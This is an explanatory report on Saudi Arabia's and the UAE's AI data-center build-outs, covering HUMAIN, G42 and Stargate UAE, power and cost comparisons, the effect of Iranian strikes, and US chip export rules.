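# The Debate over Frontier AI Compute in Saudi Arabia and the UAE

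## What are Saudi Arabia and the UAE building, and with whom?

Since 2025 the United States has let state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy its most advanced AI chips and plan some of the largest data centers outside the country. Supporters of the policy think it binds two rich, energy-exporting governments to American technology. Critics think it gives those governments some control over advanced AI, which they may use in ways Washington would not choose.

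The dispute is about compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute requires electricity and a very large number of specialized chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A shortage of either can delay a project. Few companies can make these chips, and Gulf buyers have needed an export license from the US government to get them. The chips also cannot run until the substation that powers them is ready. Developers therefore measure data centers by the power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), with 1 GW equal to 1,000 MW.

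A plan from HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, allows a rough conversion from megawatts to chips. In October 2026 HUMAIN said it would install about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs in up to 84 MW of new capacity. That is about 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 1 GW would hold very roughly 320,000 GPUs. *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a breakdown of the plan, with 14 MW for about 6,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then 70 MW for about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin generation. The ratio depends on the chip, at 2.3 kilowatts for each Blackwell and 3.3 for each Vera Rubin, so a gigawatt could hold about 430,000 Blackwell chips or 300,000 Vera Rubin chips. Each newer chip also does more work, so megawatts measure a site's size but only loosely indicate its computing power.

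A company first announces a project, then the US government authorizes the chips, the supplier delivers them, and the operator switches them on. Most of the large numbers in this debate come from announcements.

### HUMAIN

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. Aramco, the state oil company, has since bought 49%, leaving PIF with 51%, according to the companies' announcement as reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets of its own.

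HUMAIN has an unusually wide remit. It develops and operates data centers, rents out compute as a cloud service, sells AI applications to industry and trains its own models. Its owners call its ALLaM system one of the most powerful Arabic language models, a claim that doesn't compare it with frontier models (the most capable models anywhere). HUMAIN's model-making is still mostly an ambition. Its business hosting other companies' chips is further along, though much of that is also still only planned.

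The biggest agreements date from November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. Elon Musk announced that HUMAIN and his AI company, xAI, would develop a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The companies said in a statement carried by TechAfrica News (2025) that it would be xAI's first major deployment outside the United States and would help train and run future versions of Grok, xAI's model. In the same statement, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a dedicated zone in Riyadh. At 3 kilowatts each, 150,000 GPUs would need around 450 MW. All the data centers in the kingdom totaled 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official data cited in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

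HUMAIN's totals have shifted several times, and some of them are easy to misread:

- In May 2025 NVIDIA described a Saudi build-out of up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 chips.
- By November 2025 the plan had become up to 600,000 chips over three years. But as Middle East AI News noted in *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, the larger number includes sites in the United States, so it is not a forecast of compute on Saudi soil.
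- In September 2026 HUMAIN's published roadmap was 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Two months later PIF and Aramco gave 3 GW by 2030.

PIF and Aramco did not explain the jump from 1.9 to 3 GW. Aramco's computing assets may account for some of it, or the two figures may cover different things, since the first is for "AI computing capacity" and the second for data center capacity. The safest reading is that 3 GW is the current target and that nobody outside the company can say exactly what it includes.

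The October plan with Nvidia is far smaller and more specific. Its 27,000 chips are less than 5% of the 600,000, and HUMAIN has not said whether they count toward that total. Of the 70 MW of Vera Rubin systems, 50 MW would go to an unnamed US customer, targeted for June 2027, and 20 MW to HUMAIN's own cloud a month or two later. EconoTimes noted that both pieces still depend on final agreements. The Blackwell portion should start arriving in the last quarter of 2026.

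HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have broken ground on 100 MW of data centre capacity at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, as part of a 360 MW phase, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED expects the first 100 MW in 2028, while Arab News's *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that operations will begin in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both schedules fall far short of the plan in February 2025, when DataVolt and Neom, the development that contains Oxagon, were aiming for 1.5 GW at the site by 2028. The campus's only named customer so far is Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. In Riyadh, HUMAIN is seeking a contractor for another 100 MW, a job worth about $1 billion according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data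 centre* (2026).

In November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million for chips and power connections, Arab News reported in *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million will buy GPUs for roughly 25 MW, and up to $373 million will pay for substations and lines that could serve 1 GW, about forty times the capacity the loan will equip with GPUs.

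In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized exports of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips to HUMAIN and its Emirati counterpart G42, apparently up to 35,000 for each company. At the Blackwell ratio above, 35,000 chips would use about 80 MW. It is unclear from public reporting how many have reached Saudi Arabia or how many are running.

### G42 and Stargate UAE

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group whose businesses include Core42, which sells cloud and AI services, and Khazna, which builds and runs data centers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The sovereign fund Mubadala backs G42. Microsoft has been a minority shareholder since April 2024, when it announced a $1.5 billion investment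 that came with a seat on G42's board.

That ownership may change. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told her that outside capital, and possibly an American majority, would help G42 keep its access to US chips. If he is right, the Emirati side is willing to consider giving up formal control of its main AI company to keep buying from Nvidia, which suggests it thinks the US has more leverage.

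G42's largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described 5 GW of data centers across 10 square miles. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. According to the same document, the compute is reserved for US hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centers at the largest scale) and approved cloud providers. The commercial pitch is the UAE's location, within 2,000 miles of nearly half the world's population.

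Stargate UAE is the first piece, a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion. It is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building data centers in the United States. Under the plan OpenAI announced in May 2025, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The UAE expects to use the cluster as well as host it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says it could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Emirati ministries would apparently buy their AI as customers of US companies, which would be consistent with the reservation for those companies.

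The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026, but as of early December no public report confirms that it is running. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would be operating before the end of the year. Reuters repeated the date for the 200 MW in September, as did EconoTimes in *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) in late October. A newswire release published on IT Business Net on November 17, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the capacity as "supposed to be live this year." The partners could still meet the target, and part of the 200 MW may already be in testing.

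Filling 200 MW would take about 85,000 GPUs at HUMAIN's ratio of Blackwell chips to power, more than twice the 35,000 that the US authorized for G42 in November 2025. This gap matters less now because a July 2026 US rule lets approved organizations in the UAE receive such chips without individual licenses.

The other 4 GW is much less certain. After Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026, officials began planning to spread the later phases over several sites, four people familiar with the project told Reuters. G42 responded that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

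### Shareholdings and other ties

Abu Dhabi holds its stakes in American AI companies mainly through MGX, an investment company it set up in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it. By early 2026 MGX had joined funding rounds at three leading US developers, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It was also an initial equity funder of the American Stargate venture, along with SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. The current size of these holdings is harder to establish, because MGX was one of many investors in each round and later fundraising will have changed the percentages.

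Gulf funds may invest more in OpenAI. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026 covering energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI is therefore a future operator of Abu Dhabi's largest cluster, a supplier to its government and a company in which Abu Dhabi invests.

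Saudi Arabia has a smaller version of the same arrangement. HUMAIN announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, which is meant to use HUMAIN's 500 MW site. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI that month, which converted HUMAIN's stake into SpaceX shares.

Both countries depend on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced his departure in November 2026. Huang had dealt with Gulf leaders personally. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said he expected Nvidia to honor its existing contracts but announce fewer large new ones.

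| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | HUMAIN | G42 |
| Control | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Sheikh Tahnoun; Mubadala and Microsoft are backers |
| Announced | 3 GW by 2030, on several sites | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE |
| Authorized, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips; wider access since July 2026 |
| Next capacity due | 14 MW from late 2026, 70 MW in mid-2027 | 200 MW by the end of 2026 |
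| Confirmed running | No public figure | No confirmation by early December 2026 |
| Main US partners | Nvidia, xAI, Amazon | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, Microsoft |
| Investments in US AI developers | xAI, through HUMAIN | OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, through MGX |

### How the two models differ

The clearest difference is that Abu Dhabi had American operators as customers, and a US government statement about who may use the compute, before it started building. It also uses separate companies to build (G42) and invest (MGX), although the same man oversees both. Saudi Arabia has put nearly everything into one company, which has to find tenants site by site.

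That leaves HUMAIN with a harder financial problem. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, 3 GW would cost around $90 billion, while Aramco's cash and the November loans total just over $3 billion. The comparison is crude, since tenants often pay for their own chips, but it helps explain why HUMAIN wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and is seeking $2.5 billion from investors for new data centers. It also plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the fund will invest only in companies that commit to running some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employing people in the country, so HUMAIN is in effect willing to fund some of its own customers.

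The contrast is only partial. HUMAIN talks more about building a complete national AI industry, with its own cloud and models, but its largest named partners are also American. The one plan that specifies who gets the newest chips allocates 50 MW to an unnamed US customer and 20 MW to HUMAIN.

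## Is the Gulf a cheaper, faster and safe enough place to build?

Promoters of Gulf data centers usually start with the low cost of energy. Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, has promised "the lowest-cost energy to build data centres anywhere in the world", according to Middle East Eye. The same article cites an estimate by the consultancy Roland Berger that commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50% less than the global average.

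Power looks cheap in Saudi Arabia, but in the UAE it may well cost more than in the United States. In both countries, the price of electricity probably matters less than how soon a site can start running. Since early 2026, developers have also had to consider whether Iran will attack the site.

### Electricity and the cost of computing

The most detailed Saudi figures come from KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center that advises the government. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Energy*, put the kingdom's cloud computing tariff at about $0.048 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), though they note that the government has not yet decided exactly what AI data centers will pay. The paper mostly plays down this price advantage, though a Saudi energy institute might be expected to promote it.

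One study calculated what a Saudi data center would have to charge for each unit of computing to recover its costs over 15 years, under different assumptions. This break-even price fell from more than $3.40 per exaFLOP (a billion billion calculations) when the site ran at about 10% of capacity to about $0.50 near 80%. More efficient chips also lowered the price sharply, while doubling the cost of electricity raised it by only 10% or a little more.

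Some of their assumptions are dated. They put capital costs at $10,000 per kilowatt of capacity, but Stargate UAE's price works out at about $30,000. Redoing their calculation with the higher figure cuts electricity's share of the lifetime cost from about 18% to 7%, so the tariff probably matters even less than they found. They also seem to hold capital costs fixed as chips improve, which would exaggerate the benefit of better chips, since those usually cost more.

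Using the same older hardware as an international study, Alshehri and colleagues estimate that compute in Saudi Arabia costs $1.07 per exaFLOP, about 3% below the middle of the study's range of $1.00 to $1.20. The study assumed much higher electricity prices. Some accounts credit KAPSARC with finding that Saudi data centers cost up to 30% less than those elsewhere, but Alshehri and colleagues took that number from another publication, Techusiness.

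The energy argument is weaker still for the UAE. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, estimates similar total costs for building and running a hypothetical 100 MW site in the UAE and the United States. Energy is cheaper in the United States, which also has a milder climate and a more developed data center industry. The main US disadvantages are higher building costs and permitting delays.

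If those totals are right, American companies must have other reasons for going to Abu Dhabi. GovAI suggests subsidies, a hedge against delays at home, or business opportunities created by investment. The last would fit the Gulf funds' large stakes in US AI developers. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE. They also leave out how long a large site waits for a grid connection, and a shorter wait may be the UAE's biggest advantage.

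### Speed

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) focuses on timing. The paper is part of a political argument for building AI in democracies, but its financial model can be judged separately. It models a 100 MW data center full of Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. The model projects costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, then adds a value for the business at the end. The paper averages two versions of each case, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which gas turbines supply power in the meantime.

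The UAE came first, with a lifetime value 3.5% above that of the United States. Its time to power, from a project's approval to its first running chips, was about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners.

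A one-year delay costs the US site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Most of the delay figure follows from a single assumption, that income arriving a year late is worth 5.7% less. Developers with more expensive financing would lose a larger share, as would an AI company that needs the chips to train its next model. The paper discusses the AI company's loss but apparently doesn't put a number on it.

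*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares grid power with on-site solar and gas in the United States. It too finds that the value of starting earlier outweighs differences in energy costs.

A 100 MW site running all year would use 876 million kWh. If power cost $0.04 less per kWh in the Gulf than in the United States, a Gulf site would save about $35 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when new, so the annual saving would be less than a week's revenue.

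That comparison understates the value of cheap power a little, because the saving recurs every year, while a delay postpones much of a data center's revenue rather than eliminating it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* provides figures for a better comparison. Power at its US site costs 7.5 cents per kWh, and doubling that price adds $441 million over the site's life. At that rate, a 4-cent discount would save about $235 million. A three-month delay costs $178 million and a six-month delay $353 million, so the discount would offset a delay of roughly four months.

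The real gap is probably narrower than 4 cents. The Saudi cloud tariff is 2.7 cents below the US price in the model, and the extra electricity needed for cooling offsets part of that difference. Existing Saudi data centers buy about 1.5 kWh for every 1 kWh that reaches their computers, mostly because of cooling, while the modeled US site buys 1.15. Each kWh that reaches the computers therefore costs about 7.2 cents in Saudi Arabia and 8.6 cents in the United States, a difference worth about $12 million a year at 100 MW. New Saudi sites with better cooling should save more.

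| Study | Places | Measure | Result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | UAE, US and eight others | Lifetime value, including revenue and timing | UAE 3.5% ahead of US | Saudi Arabia |
| GovAI | UAE and US | Total cost | About equal | Grid-connection time |
| Alshehri and colleagues | Saudi Arabia | Cost per unit of computing | Utilization and chips matter more than tariffs | Construction delays |

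These results are compatible, since a site that costs about the same in both countries but opens slightly sooner in the UAE should be worth slightly more there. But nobody has compared Saudi Arabia with the UAE on the same terms, and combining the studies would be risky because their assumptions differ. For example, the Saudi analysis assumes a 10% cost of capital, while the Carnegie model assumes about 6%.

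The UAE's lead is also fragile. It is worth about $350 million on a 100 MW site, less than half the value of a 5% increase in revenue. The paper rates its confidence in timelines outside the United States as only moderate to low, and the 22-month figure is based largely on forecasts for one project, Stargate UAE. Some American sites are also much faster than the US average. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, started its first phase after thirteen or sixteen months, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used.

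Stargate UAE was announced in May 2025, so the 22-month estimate runs to March 2027. If the first 200 MW starts this month, as the partners promised, the project will beat that estimate.

Saudi Arabia's record so far is less encouraging. Alshehri and colleagues expected HUMAIN's first 50 MW in late 2025, but a year later the company has not said publicly how much capacity is running. HUMAIN's November loan provides more money for substations and power lines than for chips, which suggests that the company's managers also see grid connections as a constraint.

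### Grid capacity and water

A country that can connect one large site quickly may still struggle to supply ten. Running at full power all year, the completed 5 GW UAE campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. That is more than 5% of what all the Gulf countries generated in 2023, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at just over 800 TWh. The campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Its 44 TWh would be only about 1% of US generation.

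Saudi Arabia faces a similar problem. In the highest-growth scenario of Alshehri and colleagues, the kingdom adds about 3 GW of AI capacity by 2030, and its data centers use up to 42 TWh a year, almost 12% of national electricity. HUMAIN's current target of 3 GW would alone bring the country roughly to that level. Alshehri and colleagues doubt that every announced project will go ahead, and they consider a total of about 1 GW, with no major AI expansion, a credible basis for planning.

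New power plants and lines can close the gap, and the Saudi grid operator plans to expand its transmission network from about 96,000 km to 160,000 km by 2030. Fuel is harder to assess. Middle East Eye reports that Saudi Arabia still burns oil for a little over a third of its electricity. Oil burned for power cannot be exported, so the low tariff may understate what the extra electricity costs the state.

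Cooling also takes water, most of which the UAE has to manufacture. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs there would use 34.3 million liters a year with evaporative cooling. At that rate, the roughly 85,000 chips needed to fill Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would use about 2.8 billion liters a year. That figure is probably too high for a new AI site, since designs that recirculate their coolant use much less water. The added cost of the heat seems manageable. In the Carnegie Endowment model, a site in a hot climate costs $60 million more over its life than one in a cool country like Finland, or about a third of the cost of a three-month delay.

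### The war with Iran

All three studies describe a Gulf at peace, apart from some extra scenarios in the Carnegie paper. War began in February 2026, and Iran responded to US and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack.

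Iran's state news agency claimed that the military had chosen the Bahrain data center because Amazon was supporting US forces. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) similarly blames Washington for turning commercial sites into military assets. David Goldman of CNN, in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes the attacks as part of a broader Iranian strategy of responding to military force with economic damage. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different advice. Operators could lower the risk by keeping military work elsewhere if that work attracts the attacks, but any prominent American site is a target if Iran mainly wants to cause economic damage.

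Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, six months after the strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

Emirati officials have begun planning for more attacks. Besides spreading the later phases of the campus across the country, they are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling, Reuters reported. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how this would affect costs or schedules.

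Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of the war with two scenarios:

- In a short war, construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital investment each year. Returns in the UAE fall to 1.7% below those in the United States.
- In a prolonged war, the delay is a year, those costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1%. Returns fall to 7.8% below the US level, and the UAE drops from first place to sixth.

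The UAE ranks behind the United States in both scenarios, so even a short war is enough to reverse the ranking. The paper calls its estimates highly uncertain, and its insurance assumption may be too low. It cites one report that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting started, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since an owner might insure only part of a site and prices may have fallen since. But a 100 MW site at Stargate UAE's price costs about $3 billion, so even a 1% premium would be $30 million a year, nearly as much as the site would save if its power were 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than in the US.

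The scenarios also leave out revenue lost after a successful attack. Six months offline would cost a new 100 MW site up to $1.2 billion, more than three times the UAE's original advantage. Very roughly, a 30% chance of one such outage over the site's life would cancel that advantage, before counting repairs or any insurance payout.

There is still a reasonable case that the harm will be temporary. Researchers at the Baker Institute (2026), a policy center at Rice University in Texas, wrote in April that they expected the Gulf to remain prominent in AI, though they could not yet know how long Amazon's sites would be down. Companies' behavior since then is stronger evidence. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nebius all made new agreements or plans in the region in the second half of 2026, though several are preliminary and commit them to little. Reuters's sources expect the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus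 to continue with some added protection. That protection should be affordable, because computing equipment makes up 70 to 80% of a data center's capital cost, so a 20% increase in everything else would add only 4 to 6% to the total.

The later phases are more likely to be delayed. Each additional site will presumably need its own substation and power lines, so spreading the campus out could take away some of the speed that made the UAE attractive.

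### Are Saudi sites less exposed?

Saudi Arabia may be safer than the UAE, but the evidence is thin. None of the three damaged Amazon data centers was in Saudi Arabia, though that may be because Iran found fewer prominent American sites to attack there. No public study compares the two countries' risk, and the insurance estimate covers the Gulf as a whole.

Saudi Arabia has more choice about where to build. Alshehri and colleagues found about 41% of the kingdom's existing capacity in Dammam, on the Gulf coast facing Iran, and 38% in Riyadh, well inland. HUMAIN's next projects include one in Riyadh and one at Oxagon on the Red Sea, more than 1,000 km from Iran. Distance gives air defenses more time, but Iran's longer-range missiles could still reach both sites. Distance also wouldn't help much if Iran picks its targets by tenant, since the Saudi plans also depend on Amazon and xAI. Oxagon,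 the site farthest from Iran, may also be slow to build. Alshehri and colleagues expected it to start with 300 MW in 2028, but MEED now expects only the first 100 MW that year.

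## Who controls the chips and the models once they are in the Gulf?

Several parties have different kinds of power over a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The host state controls the territory, so it can regulate or inspect the site, cut its electricity, or seize it. The companies that own and operate the data center decide who can log in and which models run. Suppliers such as Nvidia and OpenAI control access to new chips and model updates. The US government regulates exports, so it can block future shipments and restrict where chips go after delivery.

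Compute sovereignty is a state's ability to decide what the compute on its territory does, and to keep it running if a foreign supplier or government objects. A Gulf state can have partial sovereignty. If Washington stopped chip exports, the chips in a data center that G42 runs itself would probably work for years, though they would fall behind newer ones. OpenAI and Oracle, however, are due to operate Stargate UAE. Abu Dhabi could lock them out, but it would lose access to OpenAI's newest models and probably to replacement chips. Saudi Arabia similarly has more control over HUMAIN's own cloud than over the zone that Amazon will manage in Riyadh.

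### Landlords and digital embassies

In *The Landlord Question*, Jesse Marks of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a think tank, compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord. The kingdom supplies the site and the electricity and sets the rental terms, and foreign AI companies move in with their own hardware, software and clients. Marks argues that this is a stronger position than selling oil, because a tenant can't easily leave once its data, customers and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) are on the site.

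He is probably right about customers and computing capacity, but model weights are easy to move. Even an advanced model's weights take up only a few terabytes, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). A tenant can keep copies elsewhere, so a landlord would struggle to deny it access to its model. The tenant's bigger worry is theft, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

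Marks also asks whose law would govern a model that an American company trained in Saudi Arabia, and whether Riyadh could block a US demand to disclose it. He finds no settled answer and thinks the uncertainty helps explain why companies have announced few plans to train models there.

One proposed solution is "digital embassies," which would let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems in a Gulf data center under their own national laws. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both produced such proposals, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). For example, French law would determine who may see a French ministry's records stored in Riyadh. But the host country would still control the land and electricity, so the arrangement would depend on the host keeping its word.

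A digital embassy also might not shield data from American law. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from US companies wherever the servers are. That includes records of what users ask an AI system, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. A national oil company's questions could reveal its production forecasts, and a ministry's could show which crises it is preparing for. Gulf governments that buy AI from American operators therefore give up some secrecy even if the data never leaves the country.

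### US terms before July 2026

American control over the chips rests mainly on a 2023 license requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

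In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. It also included controls on closed model weights (those a developer keeps private) and baseline security standards for approved data centers, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It left the 2023 license requirement for the Gulf in place.

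The May 2025 deal with the UAE reportedly included a quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Patel and colleagues reported that G42 would keep 20%, or 100,000 chips a year, and US companies would get the rest. At HUMAIN's ratio of Blackwell chips to power, the full quota would fill about 1.15 GW of data centers each year, slightly more than all of Stargate UAE.

The approvals in November 2025 were much smaller. The limit of 35,000 GB300 chips, or their equivalent, gave G42 about a third of its reported annual share. Both G42 and HUMAIN had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and BIS would monitor compliance. The statement didn't list the requirements, so it is hard to know how much protection the UAE lost when the rules changed the following July.

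### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The new rule moved the UAE into a group of favored US trading partners for many military and civilian goods, partly in return for its support in the war with Iran. AI chips are a partial exception. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, they still need a license unless the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) and all end users are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

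- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Anthropic is not on the list, although MGX has invested in it. MGX is not on the list either, but BIS says it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

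The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and doesn't mention the reported 80/20 split between US companies and G42. The split may still apply under an unpublished agreement, since BIS describes the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework. But the published rule would allow G42 to buy far more than 100,000 chips a year.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to become US companies by then. If they don't, they must apply to stay on the list through the same process as any other company, so they may still be able to keep their approval. Expiry would affect only new license-free shipments. Nothing in the rule requires G42 to return or switch off chips it already has, so it has a reason to buy early.

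The rule doesn't define a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In September, 东方财富网 (East Money, 2026), a Chinese financial news site, relayed a report that G42 might set up a new entity in the United States instead of selling a majority stake, but that the company had not made a final decision. No completed conversion had become public by early December, four months before the deadline.

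American majority ownership could give Washington more influence over G42's operations, but the company's data centers would still be on Emirati territory. Washington's influence would also depend on who the new owners were and whether they had real power over management. A new US holding company with the same people in charge might satisfy the rule but change very little about how G42 is controlled.

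### What Saudi Arabia still needs

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's approved list. HUMAIN still needs a license for advanced AI chips, and so do American companies that want to send them to their own Saudi data centers. Just Security's contributors expected Saudi Arabia to seek the same treatment as the UAE, but BIS had not announced such a change by early December.

Instead, BIS has made the license requirement for Saudi Arabia more secure. Since May 2025 that requirement had depended partly on BIS's policy about which of its rules to enforce. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally restored it for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule added license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an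 exemption for US-headquartered companies if exporters report the shipments. The exemption doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so Amazon needs a license to receive chips in Riyadh, though it doesn't need one in the UAE, or in Malaysia if the exporter files reports.

Most of the capacity planned in Saudi Arabia, including xAI's 500 MW site, depends on licenses that the US has not publicly granted. At the Blackwell ratio of chips to power, that site alone would need more than 200,000 chips, about six times HUMAIN's November 2025 limit.

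Ties to China may be one reason for the difference. Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024 on the condition that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Saudi Arabia made no such break, and Huawei equipment remains in the 5G network of the Saudi operator STC, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, though HUMAIN has said it won't build on Chinese technology. But BIS didn't cite Huawei when it explained the UAE's upgrade, and G42's past ties to China may have contributed to the State Department's doubts in 2025 about selling it chips.

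G42 continued to use Chinese AI after it broke with Huawei. It later worked with an Abu Dhabi university on K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's open Qwen models. Export controls on American chips do little to stop a Gulf company from choosing a Chinese model that anyone can download.

### Could China use the chips?

China could benefit from Gulf chips through diversion (someone passing the hardware to a buyer the US hasn't approved) or remote access (a Chinese company using the chips over the internet). Patel and colleagues consider diversion from the UAE unlikely because American companies would operate or use most of the chips. They quote David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, who said an inspector could simply count the server racks.

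That is a reasonable argument for a few very large sites, as long as inspectors can get in. But American inspectors need the host country's cooperation, so it matters whose territory the sites are on. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with the authorities there.

Counting the racks in a data center doesn't control who uses the chips remotely. Contributors to Just Security argued in July that the UAE rule had removed the limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centers, because those limits were conditions of export licenses that G42 no longer needed.

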